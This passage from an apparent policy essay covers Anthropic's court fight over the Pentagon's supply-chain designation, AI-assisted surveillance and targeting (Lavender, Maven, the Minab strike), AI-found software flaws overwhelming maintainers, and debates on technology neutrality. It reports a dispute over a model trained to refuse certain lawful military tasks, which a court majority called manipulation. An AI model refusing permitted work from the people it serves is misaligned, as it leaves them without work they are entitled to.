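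The department also had a serious case. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. Congress can forbid agencies to buy location data if it thinks they should not. A supplier that forbids it by contract is making public policy, and other suppliers could use the same power for worse reasons. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, who called it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Axios that the department already had sufficient policies on AI.

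The department also needs to know that its systems will work. Writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This argument is persuasive for a system that has to respond to an attack in seconds, but much less so for analyzing browsing histories, where a refusal would cause delay and the agency could give the work to another model or to its own staff.

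Amodei's argument describes the law better than it justifies letting Anthropic decide the matter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Its limit on surveillance therefore amounted to a promise by the customer. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, also in Axios, thought neither the Pentagon nor a company was a good choice to write the rules for a democracy.

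OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, as it stood at the start of March 2026, did not explicitly prohibit the use of purchased data on Americans, Axios reported. The Pentagon could thus find another supplier for work that Anthropic refused. A limit that one company sets for itself usually does little to protect the public unless its competitors adopt it too or the law imposes it on all of them.

### The rulings so far

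On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. Formal designations followed under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, provisionally in March and finally on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called Anthropic a danger to it.

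The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed in the other case. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

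The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The law before Lin requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority there decided that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The judges also described the facts differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms once the department had the model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, reasoned that the company could enforce them through training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system relying on Claude might therefore "fail to engage". Both can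 be right, since a company may be unable to alter a model after delivery but still train it beforehand to refuse certain tasks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Seventeen former national security officials supported a rehearing and warned that the decision could discourage developers from building safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

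On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

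These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier. Even if Anthropic won completely, agencies could still buy the same data and analyse it with another company's model.

### What cheap reading does to the old rules

Nearly everything Amodei described was possible before language models. Brokers sold the records, and private investigators combined them. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was secretly collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. This history supports the view that AI surveillance is a cheaper form of data mining.

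The cost of combining and reading records matters to the law. Justice Stevens's "practical obscurity" and Justice Alito's "large team of agents" both describe an expense that used to protect people. The National Security Agency could store millions of phone records, but it could not have had someone read every citizen's messages, purchases and travel history and write a summary. If a model can do this for a few dollars, a rule that limits how agencies collect records but not how they combine them protects people less than it once did. Such a rule needs a new justification under the reasoning the Supreme Court applied to phones in *Riley*.

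Other rules have lasted better. *Chatrie* extended an 18th-century constitutional protection to Google's location data without a new statute. Amodei's claim that the law has not caught up is therefore more convincing for data that agencies buy than for data they have to demand.

Using AI to read records cheaply also helps some kinds of surveillance much more than others. The search for unknown terrorists remains unreliable as long as each new test relies on the same misleading records. Building a profile of a person the agency has already chosen is easier, and Jonas and Harper recommended this for known suspects. In 2006, an agency had to be selective about whom it profiled, because each profile took hours of work. With a cheap enough model, it could profile everyone first and look for reasons to suspect them later.

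Congress could require an agency to have a specific reason before it compiles a profile of anyone, however it got the data. Taipale's frequent-flyer example shows the difficulty, since an agency may have to search many innocent people's records to find one suspect's associates. His testimony also offers a partial solution, in which software could check all the records for a particular link, show investigators only the matches, and keep a tamper-proof log of every search. A judge could then see whether the agency had looked only for the suspect's associates or had compiled a file on every passenger.

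## How the speed and volume of advice change the risk

Critics often say that AI tools are dangerous because of their "speed and scale", a phrase that covers three effects that can occur separately. More people can attempt something because it takes less skill or money. The same people can make more attempts because each one takes less time. People who check the advice, or respond to what others do with it, may fall behind. An agency that has the money to profile everyone still needs people to decide what to do about the profiles.

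The marginal risk formula includes the share of people who attempt something, so it covers the first effect directly. It counts only one attempt per person, so it misses some of the second. Someone with a 1% chance of success on each attempt who can make ten independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of succeeding at least once. When checkers fall behind, more attempts succeed, and well-meaning users can also cause harm by acting on advice that a slower process would have rejected.

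### One reviewer and a thousand recommendations

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to check a recommendation properly, and so can check 48 in an eight-hour shift. If a new system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, the organisation needs about 21 reviewers. If it keeps only one, that person has about 29 seconds for each recommendation.

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones with ten minutes to check each recommendation, but only 20% with 29 seconds.

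| Arrangement | Time for each check | Wrong recommendations acted on per day |
|---|---|---|
| 48 recommendations, one reviewer | 10 min | about 1 |
| 1,000 recommendations, 21 reviewers | 10 min | 20 |
| 1,000 recommendations, one reviewer | 29 s | 80 |
| 1,000 recommendations, one reviewer who checks 48 and rejects the rest | 10 min | about 1 |

With 21 reviewers, the organisation checks recommendations as well as before but makes about 20 times as many mistakes. It also acts on about 20 times as many correct recommendations. That trade-off may be good in advertising but terrible in medicine. With only one reviewer, the organisation makes four times as many mistakes as it does with 21.

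The last row shows that people can use a fast tool without acting fast. But the cautious reviewer in that row discards more than 850 correct recommendations a day, and a manager with competitors will be under pressure to use them. In every row the system is a passive tool and a person makes each decision, but a person with 29 seconds for each recommendation can do little more than confirm that it looks normal.

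### Trusting the machine over the gauges

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look for mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when better evidence is available. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task with accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students with the aid also often followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

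A student in a simulator has less at stake than a pilot or an officer, and may be less careful. But people choosing cars with a language model made a similar mistake, even though they did not have to judge a large number of cars quickly. A team of 21 reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors than assumed in the table.

### Twenty seconds for each target

Israeli officers reportedly worked even faster than the lone reviewer. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* described an AI system of that name that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets. The magazine's sources said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers did not have to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone. Longreads (2024) quotes a source who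 called them a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male.

Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes each would take about 771 shifts, which 30 officers could complete in 26 days. That is a long time in a war, but an army could manage it. If the account is right, the short checks were a policy, not an unavoidable result of the list's length.

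Lavender's reported error rate was 10%, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The errors included men who had the same name as a Hamas member and people who had inherited a member's phone number. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A useful check has to look for the kinds of mistakes the system makes. Confirming that a target was male, even if it took ten minutes, would not have revealed that he was listed because he shared a member's name.

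The system also seems to have changed whom the army considered worth targeting. Fortune (2024) notes that Israel had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. Lavender also marked low-ranking members. When each recommendation takes almost no effort to produce, an organisation can start acting on cases it used to ignore.

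The Israeli military replied that Lavender's data was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. The magazine agrees that Israel was not using fully autonomous weapons. In both accounts a person approved each strike, but the accounts differ on how much that person examined. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the evidence for the 20-second figure comes from officers who spoke anonymously.

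### A thousand targets in a day

The United States had a similar tool, Maven, in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the software, built by the data company Palantir, puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and the software ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike them. A user can then order the strike from the same screen. Maven also contained Anthropic's Claude, even while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over Claude's terms of use.

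Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Mail.ru's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University pointed out that US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, while a US-led coalition had needed six months to hit its first 2,000 in Iraq and Syria. But she thought planners might have chosen many of the Iranian targets long before.

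CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour. The best reason for believing this comes from Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, who recalled that before such software, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data from different places and 3% analysing it. By his figures, software that did all the collecting would let an analyst study 33 times as many targets just as carefully.

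Another CSIS figure suggests that some of the time saved was time people had spent on scrutiny. In US Army exercises, a team of about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000. If those 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, their combined analysis time equaled that of 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people doing only analysis would have a third as much time. The comparison is rough, since Cukor wasn't describing that cell and software can do some of the analysis.

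Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US operation, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to RTÉ. He also said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Both statements can be true, but unless the military adds people or limits the number of targets, the humans making those decisions will be in the same position as the lone reviewer.

### The school in Minab

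On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the US targeting database still listed it as a military site.

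Former military officials at first blamed people for the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the site had probably been on a list that US analysts had compiled over decades. An AI system that compared old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, might have revealed the school. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in software that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years and nobody updated the record, so haste in February 2026 can't explain these failures.

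In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise targets, and that staff had relied too much on AI. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that protect civilians, and none of them had reviewed the site. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, adds that Maven had reduced much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

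If both accounts are right, each side thought the other was responsible for checking the record. This goes further than the automation bias in the flight simulator, where the aid was at least presented as monitoring the events that people missed.

The Pentagon has not released its report. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out, nothing published so far establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The false record predated Maven. It is also uncertain whether another day of review would have helped, since reviewers who saw only the old record had little reason to doubt it. In the officials' account, speed contributed to the strike by removing chances to catch a mistake that people had made years earlier.

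Striking more targets leads to more mistaken strikes, even if speed makes no single check worse. Suppose one target in 1,000 is a school or hospital that everyone has mistaken for a military site. At the pace of the early campaign in Iraq and Syria, about 11 targets a day, there would be one such strike every three months, compared with one every day at 1,000 targets a day.

Fast software can also do some of the checking. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already found some. This could be a large improvement, as long as officers drop the targets it flags and don't treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is legitimate.

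There is little evidence so far that AI has made targeting safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied AI's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction, with no sign that it reduced harm. This increase doesn't prove that the software was responsible, because a military can also change how often it attacks and whom it targets. A faster campaign also doesn't necessarily achieve its purpose. Nine months into the Iran war, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

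### Twice as many software flaws

All three effects occur together in software security. AI models can search programs for flaws that would let an attacker in. As a result, more people can look for flaws, each search takes less time, and the programmers who have to fix them receive more reports.

CVE is the public catalogue of such flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count the next morning gave 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed most of the new entries to AI research. Attackers used only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share Clubic describes as stable.

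Most of the new flaws never harm anyone, and those that AI finds seem no more useful to attackers than others. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted research and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to this low percentage, but others worry that attackers will use twice as many flaws if the total doubles and the percentage stays the same. For example, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400.

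The increase from 2025 was smaller than this because the share was higher that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives VulnCheck's figure for 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 48,150 | 100,222 |
| Flaws newly known to have been used in attacks | 884 | 1,363 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 1.8% | 1.4% |

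The number of flaws used in attacks had risen by 54%, with almost seven weeks of the year left. VulnCheck added 495 to its list in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month, and 868 in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. In July, Garrity thought it was too early to tell whether attacks would grow along with discoveries. The November total suggests they have, though VulnCheck dates an entry by when it learned of an attack, so some later entries may involve older attacks.

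The percentage is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks attacks, does not calculate it, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. If they record thousands of minor flaws that would previously have gone unlisted, the percentage falls even though nobody is safer.

Attackers are also getting faster. Garrity found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck saw the first attempt to exploit a flaw in a supermarket refrigeration controller after 1 hour and 40 minutes.

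### Reports that wait for a person

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. The company also searched open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and reported flaws to the maintainers, often volunteers, who look after the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that on 2 November the company's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, out of 37,966 findings.

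Anthropic (2026) counts 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%, compared with about 4% by the other count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered its report.

Both figures are partly due to how new many of the reports are. Of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, 4,613 appeared after early September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers commonly get 90 days before a finder publishes the details. But the ledger gained only 15 fixes in those two months, so the backlog was growing quickly. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but KIberblick checked its individual numbers and found them correct.

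Anthropic also lacks reviewers. By October it had found about 29,000 possible flaws in open-source programs and manually reviewed about 6,000. It sent almost 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. He found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, and the other nine were still undecided. Outside experts, by contrast, had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. When Anthropic skipped this review, it left the work to maintainers like Stenberg, who had less time for it.

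In January, Stenberg ended curl's rewards for reporting flaws because AI-written reports were overwhelming his team. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a minor or moderate flaw in curl has had to report it publicly, so that more people can help assess and fix it. The team handles only serious flaws in private. Public reporting saves the team time, but it also shows attackers the lesser flaws before they are fixed.

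### When speed helps the defenders

Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage of being allowed to change the software, so they can remove flaws that attackers might otherwise find. Google fixed 433 flaws in a July 2026 update to Chrome, 401 of them found by its own staff, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs for one release of Firefox with the help of Anthropic's models.

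Finding flaws before attackers do matters most when attacks begin before users can patch. In the first half of 2026, 23% of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list showed evidence of attacks on or before the day they were published. No user could have installed a patch fast enough to prevent those attacks. Someone would have had to find the flaws earlier, which AI makes more likely.

For the other flaws, defenders gain if the patch reaches users' machines before the attacker does. The evidence conflicts on whether patching is getting faster. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) cites data from the security company Synack, in which the average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Tenable (2026) cites a report by Verizon in which the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Synack's figures come from customers who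 pay for security testing and probably respond faster than most.

Organisations can catch up by checking less. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends installing patches automatically wherever the risk of an outage is acceptable, because manual approval adds delay. This removes the reviewer, as Gwern expected, but it is often sensible because a bad patch may take a system offline for a few hours and staff can usually reverse it. The same advice would be reckless for targeting missile strikes, which nobody can reverse.

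They can also choose what to check, as the cautious reviewer did with 48 of 1,000 recommendations. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing a flaw by asking whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, already use the flaw, or can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. Agencies have three days to fix the worst flaws. Software can answer most of these questions quickly, so staff can spend their time on the few flaws that matter.

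None of this helps if nobody will write the patch. Copeland stopped issuing fixes for its supermarket refrigeration device in March 2026. Owners can only keep the device off the open internet and plan to replace it.

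## Whether algorithms are neutral about their use

An AI model that finds flaws in software can seem neutral because it is useful both to attackers and to the people who fix the flaws. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote in 2018 that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Her example was GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps people deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes her to show how widely people hold this view, although few philosophers have argued for it in detail.

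### What "neutral" can mean

People who call an algorithm neutral may mean that its outputs favour no group or view (neutrality in content), that it serves any end equally well (neutrality in use), or that its existence leaves the balance of good and harm unchanged (neutrality in effect). An algorithm can be neutral in one of these ways but not the others.

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Make Good People Do Bad Things*, imagines an online service with information about political candidates. The service treats every candidate alike, but understanding the information takes hours of work and some technical skill. Ordinary voters would rarely bother, while well-funded interest groups would use it to decide whom to support. The service's content is neutral, but it would help interest groups more than voters and give those groups more power.

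A program that writes one-sided speeches for any candidate who asks is the opposite case. Every speech favours someone, so the content isn't neutral, but the program serves all parties equally well. It could still do harm overall by filling the campaign with easily produced, misleading speeches. Finally, a party might release a chatbot that praises its own candidates and refuses to help anyone else. If only the party's committed supporters use it, it doesn't change the election result.

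| Program | Neutral in content | Neutral in use | Neutral in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed but difficult guide to candidates | Yes | No | No |
| Speechwriter for any candidate | No | Yes | No |
| Party chatbot that only supporters use | No | No | Yes |

An advertising campaign aimed at undecided voters would end the chatbot's neutrality, even if nobody changed its code. An article published by OEB compares this kind of neutrality to a ball that stays still only because the forces on it cancel out, and that rolls as soon as one force becomes stronger. Heyndels considers a similar view, that technologies carry values but always conflicting ones that cancel out, and doubts that anyone could make sense of adding up values in this way.

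### The case that values belong to people

The most explicit defence of the value-neutrality thesis is a 2014 essay by the philosopher Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech. It concerns artefacts, the things people make to perform some function. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A value is "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" that moves someone to act.
2. Only agents can endorse things and act on them.
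3. Artefacts are not agents.
4. People with opposite aims can use the same artefact, so a good or bad result reflects their aims.

Pitt concludes that artefacts contain no values and that the values people see in them belong to their makers, owners and users. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, find three more specific arguments in his essay.

Pitt argued that an artefact with values would have to contain too many of them. The president of his university may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career. Others may think it has no place at a university. Pitt thought it would be arbitrary to pick one of these as the stadium's own value. He also argued that nobody can find the values by looking. A bridge has a height and a weight, but he asked where on its blueprint anyone could point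 to a value. Finally, he argued that people who blame a machine may be trying to avoid blame themselves.

Pitt's argument relies heavily on his definition of values as endorsements. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, objects that a material object cannot contain a value under this definition, so Pitt risks assuming what he wants to prove. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels thinks Pitt has confused the act of endorsing with the thing endorsed, since fairness is a value even when nobody is endorsing it.

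Pitt also claimed that artefacts *cannot* embody values. Heyndels points out that a critic needs only one possible exception to refute this, and can still agree that most hammers are neutral.

But the thesis doesn't imply that technology is neutral in its effects. Another defence, *All Technology is Value-neutral*, holds that only persons have values but accepts that technologies advance or undermine those values. Someone can therefore agree with Pitt about where values are located and still think that a particular program will do a great deal of harm.

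### Bridges, benches and tomato harvesters

The most famous objection to neutrality comes from Winner (1986), whose *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes some 200 low overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to a biographer, the planner Robert Moses chose this height to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. Poor and black New Yorkers mostly travelled by bus, so the bridges helped to keep them away from a popular beach. Winner argued that if we ask only whether people use a road well or badly, we miss the effects its design had before anyone drove on it.

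Later scholars disputed the story about Moses. Heyndels thinks a realistic but invented case would serve just as well against a claim about what artefacts can embody. Pitt instead replied that any racism belonged to Moses. The blueprint gives numbers for the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and neither is marked as a value. If bus makers had responded by building lower buses, everyone could have passed under the same bridges.

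This reply does not refute Winner's claim. He used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and a bridge can change who gets to a beach without having any mental states.

Winner's tomato harvester is a better example because it does not depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000 and so made sense only for large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though they produced more tomatoes. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, but Winner knew of nobody who thought these changes were the result of a plot.

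A defender can answer that the economic system caused this, since small farmers with access to cheap loans might have shared a harvester. Winner accepted that social conditions matter, but he thought people who explain everything by them imply that the machines don't matter at all. A harvester that cost $500 would probably have had quite different effects under the same economic system.

He also described some technologies as inherently political. An atom bomb is so dangerous that any government with one needs a strict chain of command to control it. Solar power may suit a democracy but doesn't require one. Most algorithms are more like solar power, because their owners can run them under many different arrangements.

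Miller tries to meet Pitt's challenge to find the values in artefacts. Miller argues that an artefact embodies a value if its function reflects that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. One of Miller's examples is a city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on it.

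Heyndels supplies a reply for the defender, that the metal in the bench is the same whatever its purpose and only people interpret it. The test's standard for condemning a design is also hard to meet, since a city could say, perhaps truthfully, that the bars help elderly people stand up. A general-purpose language model has so many reasonable justifications that the test would rarely give grounds to condemn it as a whole, so the test is more useful for judging individual features.

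Pitt might accept that artefacts reflect their makers' values but call this trivial, since all human decisions reflect values. Miller answers that artefacts last longer than most decisions. In 2016, 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks still helped to control the US nuclear arsenal. Organisations keep old software partly because it contains years of small corrections that nobody remembers making. A value judgement in such a program can therefore keep affecting people long after anyone could explain or defend it. Laws and customs can also last a long time, but people at least know they exist.

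Heyndels argues that we could not tell from a complete physical description of a hammer whether it was good or broken, because that depends on what the hammer is for. Historians and sociologists can find out what an artefact is for by ordinary means, such as reading documents and watching how people use it. If they discover that someone designed an artefact for a cruel purpose, and that people mostly use it for that purpose, Heyndels thinks they have found a value in the artefact.

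Functions can also be unintended. In 2009, two people showed that an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Presumably nobody at HP wanted this, but Heyndels argues that a product can go against fairness by contributing to inequality, whatever its designers intended.

A defender of Pitt could welcome much of this. Heyndels says that the values in artefacts come from human intentions or culpable neglect, and that only people can be responsible. Heyndels also thinks an artefact's value can change if most people begin to use it for something else. A program's value could then change while its code stayed the same, which sounds rather like Pitt's view that the value was always in the users.

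By this point the dispute is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. Miller notes that Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, defended himself at Nuremberg by saying that he had dealt only with technical matters. If Heyndels is right, that excuse fails, because designers are responsible for the functions they build in and for harm they should have foreseen. The excuse also fails under Pitt's thesis, because if all the values belong to people, some of them belong to the designers.

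Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that philosophers since Winner have focused too much on individual artefacts and their immediate effects. This criticism is reasonable for algorithms, since a ranking formula does very little without websites to rank and people who want to be ranked first. Heyndels also thinks neutrality is much harder to defend for whole systems than for single objects. This is partly because whole systems include people, and everyone agrees that people have values.

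### Decent people and cheaper options

Morrow restates the neutrality thesis so that evidence could refute it. In his version, an invention can do harm on balance only if its users are ignorant of what they are doing or have "vicious" preferences, meaning preferences that we could condemn someone merely for having. To refute this, he needs an invention that does harm on balance when used by informed and reasonably decent people, but he doesn't need to show that the invention itself contains values.

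Morrow begins his explanation by saying that inventions reduce the money, time or effort that some things take, and people tend to do more of those things as a result. He imagines Iris, a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 points to her, a local show is worth 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1 point. With a six-hour round trip, Broadway scores 10 − 6 = 4, so she sees the local show. A fast train then cuts the journey to an hour each way. Broadway now scores 10 − 2 = 8, so she goes to New York, although her tastes haven't changed and nobody has forced her.

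The same process can hurt everyone. A fishing community does best if every boat limits its catch, but a crew that holds back while the others don't will lose income without saving the fish. A large fishery is hard to overfish with traditional methods but easy to overfish with industrial equipment, so the fish may disappear even though no crew wanted them to.

AI-written reports of software flaws can create a similar problem. Suppose a report used to take ten hours to write and had a one in ten chance of earning a $500 reward. The expected reward was $50, or $5 an hour, so few people wrote them. With an AI model, a report takes ten minutes and has a one in 50 chance of earning the reward. The expected reward drops to $10, but that comes to $60 an hour. If a maintainer needs an hour to check each report, finding one real flaw takes 50 hours of checking instead of ten. The maintainer of curl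 stopped paying rewards after receiving large numbers of such reports.

Morrow's other example is impatience. Television made it easier to spend an evening pleasantly at home, and some people gave up activities that would have done them more good in the long run. AI assistants may similarly tempt people away from the slower web searches that gave Melumad and Yun's participants deeper knowledge.

A defender can say that these users do have vicious preferences, because they are selfish or lazy. Morrow replies that morality doesn't require people to constantly sacrifice their own interests, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. He adds that even if such failings deserve condemnation, nearly everyone has them. Insisting that a technology would be harmless among saints is like blaming the human body for the toxicity of an insecticide.

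The first reply is less convincing than the second. According to a commentary on Morrow's paper published by IEET, a fisherman who knows he is helping to destroy the fishery deserves some blame. So does someone who sends maintainers reports without reading them. But users can deserve only part of the blame, and the harm would have been smaller if the reports had still taken ten hours to write.

Morrow also suggests how to extend his model to people who are tempted to do wrong but usually resist. Suppose a student would gain 5 points from cheating on an essay, minus 3 for the effort and 4 for a guilty conscience. The total is −2, so the student doesn't cheat. If an assistant reduces the deduction for effort to 0.5, the total rises to 0.5, and the student cheats with the same conscience as before. In the formula for marginal risk, this is an increase in the share of people who attempt something.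 The student's bad motive, which the value-neutrality thesis emphasizes, is real, but it was there all along and so can't explain the change.

Making an option easier can also do good. The IEET commentary points out that technology makes monitoring cheaper, which could help a fishing community enforce its limits. So although Morrow's argument shows that decent users don't guarantee a harmless algorithm, it gives no reason to expect that a given algorithm will be harmful.

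### Value judgements inside machine learning

In a 2018 Pew survey, 40% of people thought algorithms could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought they would always reflect it. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could build a program without relying on values. She is interested in machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions about new cases.

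Her argument starts from the fact that data alone never determine what to predict. If a program is given the numbers 1, 2 and 4, the next number could be 8, because each number is double the last, or 7, because the gaps grow by one. To choose, the program needs an assumption that isn't in the data. Defenders of value-free science accept this, but want to allow only assumptions that help find the truth, such as a preference for simple and consistent theories.

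Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson doubts that anyone can keep these scientific preferences apart from social ones. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Assuming one kind of body is simpler than assuming two, but women process the drug differently, and research some twenty years later found that they had been taking nearly twice as much as they should. Many still had enough in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. The preference for simplicity, which seems purely scientific, harmed women because researchers treated men as the standard case. An engineer who fits one model to everybody may be making the same choice.

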